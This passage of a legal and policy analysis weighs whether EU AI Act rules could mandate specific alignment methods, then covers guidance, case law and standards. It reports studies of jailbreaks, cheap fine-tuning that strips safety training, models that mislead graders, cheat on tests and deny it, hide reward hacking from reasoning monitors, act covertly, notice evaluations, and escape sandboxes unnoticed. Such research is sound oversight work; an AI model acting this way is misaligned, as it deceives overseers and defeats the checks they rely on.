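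To train a model to refuse dangerous requests, a company collects examples of them and writes suitable refusals, or has another model write them. It adds harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how anthrax infects cattle, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything that mentions a disease. It then adjusts the weights until the model is likely to refuse the dangerous requests and answer the harmless ones normally.

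OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all described some version of this training in reports on their models, and of the six methods it comes closest to universal use. It works well when people simply ask for something dangerous, but much less well when they try to get around the training.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic sent 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training, and 86 percent succeeded. When they added classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, the figure fell to 4.4 percent. The classifiers increased computing use by about 24 percent and led to slightly more refusals of ordinary requests. Anthropic was testing its own product on synthetic attacks, so the exact figures may not carry over to real attackers. The difference is still large enough to matter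 for the third premise, because a filter is the most obvious substitute for refusal training and here it stopped most of the attacks that the training had let through.

The experiment does not show that a filter is enough by itself, because the model behind the classifiers had already learned to refuse. A provider that relies on a filter alone, like the one in the earlier hypothetical, would have to run its own test.

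Ordinary refusal training is unlikely to be "sufficiently robust", as the Code's measure on safety mitigations requires, for a dangerous model with public weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed most of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do the same without the developer's permission.

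Anyone can check that a model refuses, but testers need access to the model with its filters off to find out whether the refusal comes from training or from a filter.

Refusal training is also changing. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI began to replace refusals with what it calls safe completions. The model learns to answer as helpfully as it safely can, for instance by giving the general principle without the quantities, instead of either helping fully or refusing. If an official list had named refusal training in July 2025, OpenAI would have had to explain a month later why it was moving to a method it considered better. A requirement would therefore have to describe the aim, that training should make the model unlikely to give dangerous help, and many techniques of very different quality would fit that description.

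### Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback

In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the best one. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much the graders would like an answer. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

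*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, reported the best-known early result, which is about usefulness. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had no such training. Practically every chatbot developer then adopted some form of feedback training.

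The training's effect on safety depends on what the graders reward. The same procedure can teach a model to refuse requests for nerve agents, to write funnier poems or to flatter people. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and traced part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Training on human feedback can even make a model harder to supervise. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. After feedback training, the model was no better at the tasks but better at convincing the judges. The share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the texts and 18 for the programs. The judges might have done better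 with more time, but companies that buy human ratings in bulk face similar time pressure.

The problem persists in newer models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The result cannot show which part of the training was at fault, but it suggests that standard feedback training is not enough to make models honest.

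Companies could also easily avoid a requirement to use reinforcement learning from feedback without any loss of safety. For example, direct preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3, adjusts the model from the graders' choices without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The AI Office can learn from the technical documentation which technique a company used, but it would gain little by insisting on one of them. Feedback training is better understood as a tool for several of the other methods on this list.

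### Training on a written specification or constitution

A specification or constitution is a document that sets out how a model should behave and which principles take priority when they conflict. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to disclose such principles but does not require them to train their models on them.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) introduced the best-known way of using such a text in training. Anthropic had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and rewrite those answers, then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten versions. A model then compared further answers by the same principles, replacing human graders for harmful content. Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI's related technique, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

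*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which concerns loss of control. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, used deliberative alignment to teach two OpenAI models a short set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule, withholding important information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training material, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

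A thirtyfold reduction could make a method the state of the art. However, the models still occasionally misbehaved in serious ways. They had also become more likely to notice that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness was one cause of the better behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model believes that it is not being tested, though the researchers could not establish how much.

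The results from later OpenAI models are also inconclusive. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers gave the models simulated cybersecurity tasks and switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had a public Model Spec throughout this period, so the document alone evidently does not ensure that each new model behaves better than the last, though training on it differently might have helped.

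Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its published specification, but they can't tell from that behaviour how the company trained it. Testers inside the company have a better chance of finding out. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes arrangements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, that evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

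The obvious substitute for specification training is to give human graders the same rules and reward the model for answers that comply, so that it learns the rules indirectly. The headline figures from the study of covert actions compare each model before and after training. An authority that wanted to insist on specification training would also need a comparison with a model trained using graders, which those figures don't provide.

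### Filtering training data

A company can also remove dangerous material before training starts. It typically searches all the text for suspicious terms, which takes little compute, then sends the matches to a classifier and deletes the documents the classifier labels dangerous. The model then never learns, for example, the detailed laboratory methods most useful for making a pathogen. The Code lists this filtering first among its examples of safety mitigations, though it is not alignment in the strict sense.

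O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and were about as good at everything else. The researchers then retrained the filtered models, as an attacker might, on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. The models resisted this for as many as 10,000 training steps, whereas ten examples had been enough to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

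The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so an attacker with a good search engine could supply what was missing. The models were also small, and a much larger one may be able to work out some of the deleted facts from the biology and chemistry that remain.

OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, reusing the filters from GPT-4o. METR's (2025) example safety framework for companies that follow the Code lists training data filtering first among the safety mitigations. This is some evidence that specialists accept the method, but it does not show that most providers filter their data, or that those that do remove the same material.

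Outsiders can check the effect of filtering training data better than the filtering itself. They can test the model on dangerous topics and, if they have the weights, try to train the missing knowledge into it, but they cannot see the deleted documents. The public summary of training content that the Act requires is far too general to reveal them.

Output filters and vetted access are plausible substitutes for data filtering when a model's weights are private, and they still let a vetted virologist get help. If the weights are public, data filtering is the only one of the six methods with published evidence that it withstands prolonged tampering. A provider that releases a highly capable model without it therefore has few good answers if the AI Office asks what else prevents misuse. The provider could try to show that the model's knowledge of biology adds nothing to what a search engine provides.

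A demand to filter training data would be slow to take effect, because a company that has already trained its model would have to retrain it from scratch. The AI Office would probably apply the demand to the next model and restrict the release of the current one.

### Avoiding training that makes written reasoning misleading

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A second model can read this text and flag problems, such as a plan to cheat. The fifth method keeps this monitoring useful by not rewarding or penalising the model for what it writes in its reasoning. If the company did so, the model might learn to write reasoning that graders like without changing its behaviour.

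*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that, while being trained on programming tasks, found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

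In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. This is about as close to a joint position as competing laboratories come, but the recommendation is only to consider the effect, not to avoid it. OpenAI has said since its first reasoning model in 2024 that it does not want to train the chain of thought to comply with its policies. DeepSeek, by contrast, wrote in its January 2025 report on R1 that it had assessed the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.

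At the time, monitoring models' reasoning looked both cheap and effective. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper on measuring how well models can be monitored, found that monitors that read the reasoning do better than those that see only actions, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. An earlier OpenAI study was also reassuring, as it found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning and that training after pre-training made them worse at it.

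The picture had changed by the end of 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report on AISI's tests of leading models before release. Many of the properties that make a model monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures:

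- **Reasoning without writing it down.** GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over what the reasoning shows.** Recent models were better at leaving out specified content when the researchers told them to. They still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
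- **Getting past a monitor that sees only actions.** Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. About 16 percent of all runs ended in an escape that the monitor missed. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the refusals presumably came from the model's training, which suggests that training still helped considerably where the monitor failed. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Because the models were following instructions in these tests, the results show what they can do but not how often they would do it unprompted.

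The developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in the online commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models that are better at predicting text after pre-training can also do more without written reasoning, as can models with some changes to their internal design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning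 as they become more intelligent.

This weakens the case for the method but doesn't refute it. A provider could avoid penalising its model's reasoning and still end up with a model that is hard to monitor, because better pre-training can also make a model harder to monitor. The finding on reinforcement learning is also in tension with OpenAI's earlier, more hopeful one, and an official register of state-of-the-art methods based on the earlier study would soon have needed a correction.

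Verification is difficult because a finished model doesn't show what its developer refrained from doing, so an inspector would need the training records. Outsiders can test how monitorable the model is, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's tests for this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. The critique *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* objects that only one of the three types of test focuses on detecting harmful actions. In another type, researchers slightly change a question so that the model changes its answer, then check whether the reasoning reveals why. This is useful to know, but a model may reveal the influence of a hint in a quiz more readily than a plan to copy its own weights.

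Substitutes for readable reasoning exist but seem weaker. One is to monitor only the model's actions, but AISI's sandbox results show the limits of that. Another is to examine the model's internal activity. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup if written reasoning stops being informative, although the company is investing in other methods. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. A provider that gives up readable reasoning would therefore struggle to prove that its substitute is as good.

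Some lawyers also support the idea. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers must not accept less scrutable models in exchange for greater capability. They begin with incidents in summer 2026 in which AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems.

### Scalable oversight

All the methods so far assume that someone can tell good behaviour from bad. This becomes difficult when a model produces a 10,000-line program or a proof that few people can follow. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people, or weaker models, supervise a model that knows more than they do.

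In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models read a story and argue over a question about it in front of judges who could not see the text. Human judges reached the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent when the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Supervisors of superhuman models will probably face this harder situation, because they will often have all the information and still not understand it.

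*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger model, and studies how the supervisor's chance of winning changes as the gap in ability between them widens. It rates both players with Elo points, as in chess. When the model was 400 points ahead, the supervisor won about 52 percent of the debates but only about 10 percent of the games in which it had to find a hidden flaw in a program.

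AI-assisted review is closer to everyday use. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find errors in code. Reviewers preferred its criticism to that of human contractors in 63 percent of cases with naturally occurring errors, but it also reported problems that did not exist. OpenAI said at the time that it was starting to give such tools to the people who rate its models.

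Leading companies already practise scalable oversight if the term covers any use of an AI model as a supervisor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical, and constitutional training also relies on feedback from a model. If the term covers only debate and other methods that demonstrably let the weaker side supervise the stronger one, the published evidence comes mainly from experiments on reading comprehension, program errors and games. None of these experiments measured whether a leading model became less likely to escape human control, which is the systemic risk at issue.

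A company could truthfully report that it uses "AI-assisted oversight" if it had one model briefly check another's answers. An authority could do little with that report until someone defined the method more precisely.

### A verdict for each method

| Method | Use by leading providers | Effect on a systemic risk | Substitute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Nearly universal in some form | Stops direct requests, weak against skilled attackers | Possibly filters, if the weights are private | Best practice |
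| Reinforcement learning from feedback | Nearly universal | Depends on what graders reward | Other ways to train on preferences | Neither |
| Training on a specification | Anthropic and OpenAI | Large drop in covert actions, partly because models recognised tests | Graders who apply the same rules, not yet compared | State of the art for covert behaviour, on limited evidence |
| Filtering training data | OpenAI and probably others | Strong for biological threats in small models | Filters or vetted access, but only if the weights are private | State of the art for open models |
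| Not training on written reasoning | OpenAI; DeepSeek did otherwise for R1 | Prevents one cause of concealment | None that is clearly as good | Probably best practice where safety depends on reading the reasoning |
| Scalable oversight | AI-assisted review common, debate mostly research | Not yet shown | Ordinary review and monitoring | Neither |

These verdicts apply the Code's definitions, and some could be disputed. By state of the art, the Code presumably means research that helps with the risk in question, which would exclude debate, though one could include it because it is at the forefront of research. One could also deny that the fifth method is best practice if providers must formally accept a practice before it counts, since the joint paper only recommends that developers take monitorability into account.

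Feedback training is widely used but too weak or too vague to require, while scalable oversight is more advanced but too unproven. Refusal training is only partly unsuitable. A provider that did none would fall below best practice, so the AI Office could object, but few if any companies are in that position, so the requirement would change little. The problem with requiring refusal training of a particular quality is that a filter may do the job better.

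Data filtering fits the pattern less well. It is specific and affordable if the company does it from the start, and the best study of it included a determined attempt to undo the effect. The second and third premises could both hold for a very capable open model, but only in that case, and the second would fail again if the result could not be reproduced on larger models. If Meta released the weights of a model as capable as it says Muse Wonder is, it would face the strongest version of this argument about filtering, but it would also have the best legal defence because it is outside the Code.

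The case for requiring a provider to avoid training that makes a model's written reasoning misleading depends on whether the provider relies on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour. If it tells the AI Office that it does, the requirement follows from its own safety plan, because such training would undermine the plan. A provider that never relied on the reasoning would have more freedom in how it trains the model, but would have to name another safeguard.

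All six methods are at an early stage compared with multi-factor authentication. None meets all four conditions that helped data protection authorities turn advice into fines: being cheap, widely used, easy to check and uncontroversial. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI wants to help developers establish best practice, which could later inform technical standards, but does not seek to impose requirements on them.

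### Requiring a result instead of a method

A regulator that cannot specify a method may still be able to require a result, and for misuse the most promising result is resistance to jailbreaks. AISI's testers measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says this time rose roughly fortyfold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. AISI still found a way to bypass every system it tested, and protection varied between companies.

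The measurement covers the whole system, not just the training. If one company reaches seven hours with better refusals and another with better filters, an attacker faces the same obstacle, and the regulator has no reason to prefer either method. Emission limits for power plants work the same way. This approach fits the Code's rule that signatories may not release a model while its risks are unacceptable. It also means the AI Office doesn't have to decide which training method is best, which its evaluation unit would probably know less about than the companies.

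Such a limit has weaknesses, because the time depends on the testers' skill and can fall overnight if someone publishes a new trick. A fixed minimum of, say, ten hours would require every company's models to be tested by the same people, or at least under the same rules. The measure is of little use for open models, because an attacker can retrain the model instead of looking for a clever prompt. The equivalent measure for open models would be how much retraining they withstand, and data filtering may currently be the only practical way to achieve a good result. Requiring that result could therefore have almost the same effect as requiring data filtering.

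Loss of control is harder to handle in this way. An instrument in a chimney works because smoke can't react to being measured, but a capable model may well recognise a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of the runs whether it was being evaluated, as 凤凰网科技 reports, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. If a model behaves well in such a test, the regulator can't be sure that it will do so elsewhere. The regulator then has more reason to ask how the company trained the model, and in particular whether the training gave the model an incentive to hide what it was doing.

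## Guidance and harmonised standards

If the AI Office asks a company how it trained a model and finds the answer unconvincing, the finding applies only to that company. Another provider can reply that its own model is different. The fourth premise therefore depends on some way of applying a conclusion about one provider to the others. A published sanction might do this, but the Commission can also issue guidance or request a harmonised standard without accusing anyone of a breach.

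Data filtering for open models is a good test case because it came closest to meeting the second and third premises. Suppose the AI Office becomes convinced in 2027 that nobody should publish the weights of a highly capable model without first filtering dangerous biology out of its training data. The effect on other providers would depend on the form in which the office expresses that view.

### Three ways to show compliance

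Article 55(2), which Eduverse reproduces as amended, lets a provider rely on the Code until a harmonised standard appears, on the standard itself, or on alternative adequate means. Only the standard brings a presumption of conformity. A provider that has followed it only needs to show that it did so, and the AI Office must then prove that the provider breached the Act anyway. Signing the Code has no such effect. The European Parliament and Council confirmed this in July 2026 in recital 41 of the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's objectives, as drafted by Samwald and colleagues, already stated that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

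A signatory that has done everything in the Code still has a strong case, because on 1 August 2025 the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55 (CADE, *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*). If such a signatory released an unfiltered model, the AI Office could hardly argue that the Code was inadequate. It would more likely argue that the company had applied the Code badly, for example by accepting too much risk.

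Meta and other companies outside the Code have to show compliance by other means. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that such a company could do a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's. This makes the Code the benchmark even for a company that rejected it. The EU's separate code on marking AI-generated content may be taking on a similar role. The law firm Kennedys expects many organisations to treat that code as the clearest benchmark while there are no harmonised standards or detailed binding guidance.

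However, a gap analysis can only show where a company's measures fall short of the Code. The Code lists data filtering as one of eight example safety mitigations. If Meta released a model trained on unfiltered data but with another robust safeguard, the comparison would show no gap.

### The lost power to extend the Code to everyone

Until July 2026, the original Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. An implementing act is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. The Act never explained what "general validity" meant. On one reading, companies could no longer have used other means of showing compliance, so the Code would in effect have bound Meta. On a milder reading, the code would have remained one way of showing compliance, with a more formal endorsement.

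The question is now moot because the Digital Omnibus removed the approval power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that formal approval was not strictly necessary for codes with such limited effect. The new Article 56(6) requires the Commission to assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, to keep evaluating the codes, and to publish its assessment of their adequacy. Some outdated descriptions still list the approval power, including the Portuguese government's overview *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* and the version of the Act's recital 117 on ai-act-law.eu.

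The amendment left a small untidiness in Article 55(2), which still refers to an "approved" code. Recital 41 makes clear that a code which the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough. (The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, but evidently means Article 55(2).)

The Commission has kept two other powers to adopt binding rules. Under Article 56(9), it can lay down common rules if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds it inadequate. *Article 56*, a copy of the amended provision, still contains this paragraph. The Commission cannot currently use this power because the Code was ready and the Commission found it adequate. It might be able to use it after a negative assessment in the future, since the deadline seems to apply only to finishing the code. Common rules could in principle require data filtering outright.

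The other power is in Article 41, which allows "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient. A provider that departs from such a specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. This burden on the provider makes a common specification a de facto requirement of the middle degree. But the Commission can adopt one only after it has requested a standard and failed to get a satisfactory one. According to a recital in Springlex's online edition, the Commission should first consider whether a delay is due to the standard's technical complexity. A standard on alignment would almost certainly be complex enough to justify a delay on that ground.

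### Revising the Code

Revising the Code is a more realistic option. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office must encourage the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as standards emerge. In a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. They also wanted to allow emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases. On a two-year schedule, the first review would be due around July 2027.

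Within its existing structure, a revised Code could move data filtering for open models from the list of examples to an entry like those for computer security, which signatories must adopt or match. The new entry would cover every signatory at once.

Signing is voluntary, so a provider that dislikes the revised text can refuse it and use alternative means of compliance. A company can also sign only part of it, as xAI did when it signed one chapter and not the others. The drafters therefore have a reason to avoid demands that would drive away the providers they most want to bind. A filtering rule would most affect companies planning open releases, so they would be the most likely to opt out. They would still have to explain in their gap analyses why they had neither filtered their data nor done something equivalent.

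### What official guidance has covered so far

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover. A company can use them to find out whether it must mitigate systemic risks, but they do not specify which training method to use.

An answer about AI agents in the European Commission's list of common questions comes slightly closer. It cites several passages of the Code that put providers' risk management obligations into practice, including one of the eight examples of safety mitigations, on techniques for safe ecosystems of agents. That example is optional in the Code, but a reader of the answer could easily think the Commission expects it, which is one way an optional example can start to become a requirement. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary,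 though, so a provider could reasonably treat the example as optional.

Formal guidance would carry more weight with signatories than with anyone else. In recital (i) of the safety chapter, signatories accept that they must read the chapter in line with any guidance the AI Office issues on the Act, which is a stronger commitment than taking guidance into account. The commitment has no cut-off date, so it also covers future guidance.

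Recital (i) concerns interpretation, so the AI Office cannot use it to add a duty that contradicts the Code's text. Guidance that required every signatory to filter its training data would conflict with a measure that offers filtering only as an example. The office would have a stronger legal basis for explaining what "appropriate" means in a narrow case. It could advise that appropriate mitigations for a model with public weights and advanced knowledge of biology normally include data filtering or something equally hard to undo.

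### From open wording to a checklist

The October 2026 report on Commitment 8, published by the Commission's digital department, shows how an interpreter can derive specific demands from vague wording. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could satisfy the literal wording with an organisation chart that assigns each responsibility to somebody, even if that person is junior or overworked.

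According to its abstract from the European Commission, the report considers two general principles of EU law as well as the wording, context and purpose of the rules. Proportionality counts against excessive demands, while *effet utile* favours the interpretation that makes a provision effective. The report sets priorities for implementing all three measures in the commitment and turns Measure 8.1 into a checklist. The checklist doesn't change the Code's text, but companies and officials can use it to see what a company lacks.

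The same method could be applied to safety mitigations. The ordinary meaning of "sufficiently robust" in Measure 5.1 is that a mitigation must withstand people who try to defeat it. Elsewhere the Code requires signatories to test their mitigations against attackers who retrain the model, which anyone can do once the weights are public. The purpose is to reduce systemic risk, and a safeguard that disappears after ten training examples does this poorly. A checklist for open models might therefore include whether the provider has shown that its safeguards survive a realistic amount of retraining.

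A careful interpreter would probably go no further than the result that question describes and would mention data filtering as one way to achieve it, because the principle of proportionality makes it hard to exclude another method that works as well. Interpretation can therefore get quite close to a requirement without naming a compulsory method.

As of early December 2026, no comparable report on safety mitigations appears to exist. If one were published, its legal status would be open to question. The report on Commitment 8 looks more like a study than official guidance because it sets out to answer a research question, and it interprets the Code rather than the Act. Signatories could argue that recital (i) does not cover such a report, but they would be unwise to ignore a checklist published by the AI Office's own department.

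### Refusal training in the 2026 amendment

The EU legislature has now named an alignment method in an official text, though for a different purpose. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans other systems if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards.

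In recital 12, the European Parliament and Council list safeguards that a provider could use, including refusal training, data cleaning, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

This recital is about AI systems, so it is not guidance on how providers of systemic-risk models should comply with Article 55. It also gives those providers a new argument for the narrow reading of the Act, because in the same amendment the legislature linked safeguards against abusive images to the state of the art but left the general duty to mitigate systemic risk unchanged.

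The recital is more useful as a template for future guidance. It lists possible methods without ranking them and adds a test of whether they work. If the AI Office copied this formula for biological risks, refusal training and data filtering would appear in an official text, but neither would be compulsory. The formula also limits the attacks that a provider must anticipate to those "without significant technical modification". If the AI Office applied that limit to open models, the limit might exclude retraining, and data filtering's main advantage is that it withstands retraining.

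### What courts do with guidance

The Court of Justice has given non-binding texts some legal effect since at least *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), decided in 1989. Salvatore Grimaldi sought compensation in Belgium for a hand condition that was not on the Belgian list of occupational diseases, relying on Commission recommendations from the 1960s. The Court held that recommendations do not create rights that people can enforce in national courts, but that those courts must take them into consideration, especially where a recommendation helps to interpret national law or supplements binding EU rules.

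By analogy, a national judge interpreting Article 55, perhaps in a claim for damages, would have to consider official guidance that recommended data filtering but could still disagree with it. Such cases may be rare, because only the Commission enforces model providers' duties and a company would challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

*FBF* (C-911/19), from 2021, concerns what a company can do about guidance it considers unlawful. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and supervise their retail products, the French regulator announced that it would apply them, and the French banking federation sued. The Court held that nobody could directly seek to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding. However, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid, and the Court would then check whether the authority had stayed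 within the powers the legislature had given it. The Court found that the authority had done so in this case.

The judgment gives companies some protection against guidance that goes beyond the Act. If the AI Office declared data filtering compulsory for all systemic-risk models, a provider could argue that the office had created a new duty instead of explaining an existing one. But the provider might have to wait for a suitable case, and by then it would probably have decided how to train its next model. Many companies would find it cheaper to follow doubtful guidance than to contest it.

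Guidance also restricts the authority that issues it. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of heating-pipe makers, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines on how it will set fines. It cannot depart from them in an individual case without reasons that are compatible with equal treatment. If the same principle applied to guidance on Article 55, a provider that had filtered its data as recommended could object if the AI Office then called the method inadequate. The guidance would bind providers less firmly than the office, because a provider that had not filtered its data could still prove that it had complied in another way.

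For the fourth premise, this makes a conclusion about one provider relevant to others but doesn't settle their cases. The AI Office would start from its published view and treat similar companies alike, but each company could still contest both that view and its application to its own model.

### How a harmonised standard comes about

A harmonised standard has clearer legal effects, but takes much longer to produce. The Commission first sends a formal request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, it must consult the AI Board and stakeholders beforehand and require the standards to be clear and consistent. At CEN and CENELEC, a committee of experts, most of them nominated by national standards bodies, then writes a draft. National bodies collect comments and vote on the result. Finally, the Commission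 checks the standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which is when the presumption of conformity begins.

For general-purpose models, the AI Office must also assess a published standard as suitable to cover the relevant obligations before compliance with it grants the presumption of conformity, according to Recital 117 as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu. The office could therefore decline to accept a standard that did not cover mitigation adequately.

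Article 40 expressly extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models and provides for standardisation requests that cover their obligations "as applicable". As of early December 2026, however, the Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for systemic-risk models. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph on standardisation requests to Article 40, but it concerns only high-risk systems.

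The Commission first requested standards for the high-risk rules in May 2023. More than three years later, the legislature cited the standards' delay as a reason for postponing those rules. At that pace, a standard on systemic risk requested in January 2027 would not be ready before 2030. A draft standard on monitoring written reasoning, begun in early 2025, would have needed several rewrites since then.

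Article 55(2) lets signatories rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". If the first standard covered only evaluation, the article, read literally, would also stop them from relying on the Code for mitigation. It would make more sense for them to keep relying on the Code for every duty the standard did not cover, but the article does not provide for this.

### Why standards tend to prescribe processes

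ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify hazards, set criteria for acceptable risk, reduce the risks and check the result. It applies to both syringes and heart valves, so it does not prescribe a design or a level of acceptable risk. Committee experts can agree on such a sequence of steps even if their employers use competing techniques. The sequence also goes out of date slowly, because manufacturers will still need to identify hazards after today's devices are obsolete.

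A standard for systemic-risk models would probably develop in the same way. If the committee included experts from one company that filters its training data and from another that relies on vetted access, neither group would readily vote for a text that allowed only the other's method. Both could accept a requirement to consider several mitigations, test them and document the choice.

Such a standard could even weaken the case for requiring particular alignment methods. A provider that followed the process and recorded its reasons would get the presumption of conformity, perhaps despite using an older training method. This would shift the burden of proof from the provider to the AI Office, which would have to show that the result was inadequate.

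Standards can be more specific when a technique is mature. In January 2025 the Commission referenced EN 18031, a set of cybersecurity standards for radio equipment such as internet-connected devices, but added a restriction. A manufacturer does not get the presumption of conformity under the relevant clauses if the user can choose not to set a password, an option the standards bodies had left open. The Commission could similarly restrict a standard on AI models that permitted weak safeguards. But passwords are far easier to understand and check than a model's training, and almost everyone agrees that a device needs one.

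A standard on testing is also more likely than one on training because Article 55(1) already calls for "standardised protocols" in evaluation. A protocol might specify how testers should retrain an open model, for how many steps and with what material, before measuring whether it can help with a pathogen. If models trained on filtered data passed and those trained on unfiltered data failed, the protocol could influence training more than a text that recommended filtering, even though the protocol would not mention it. The protocol would still need a pass mark, which a testing standard might leave to the provider.

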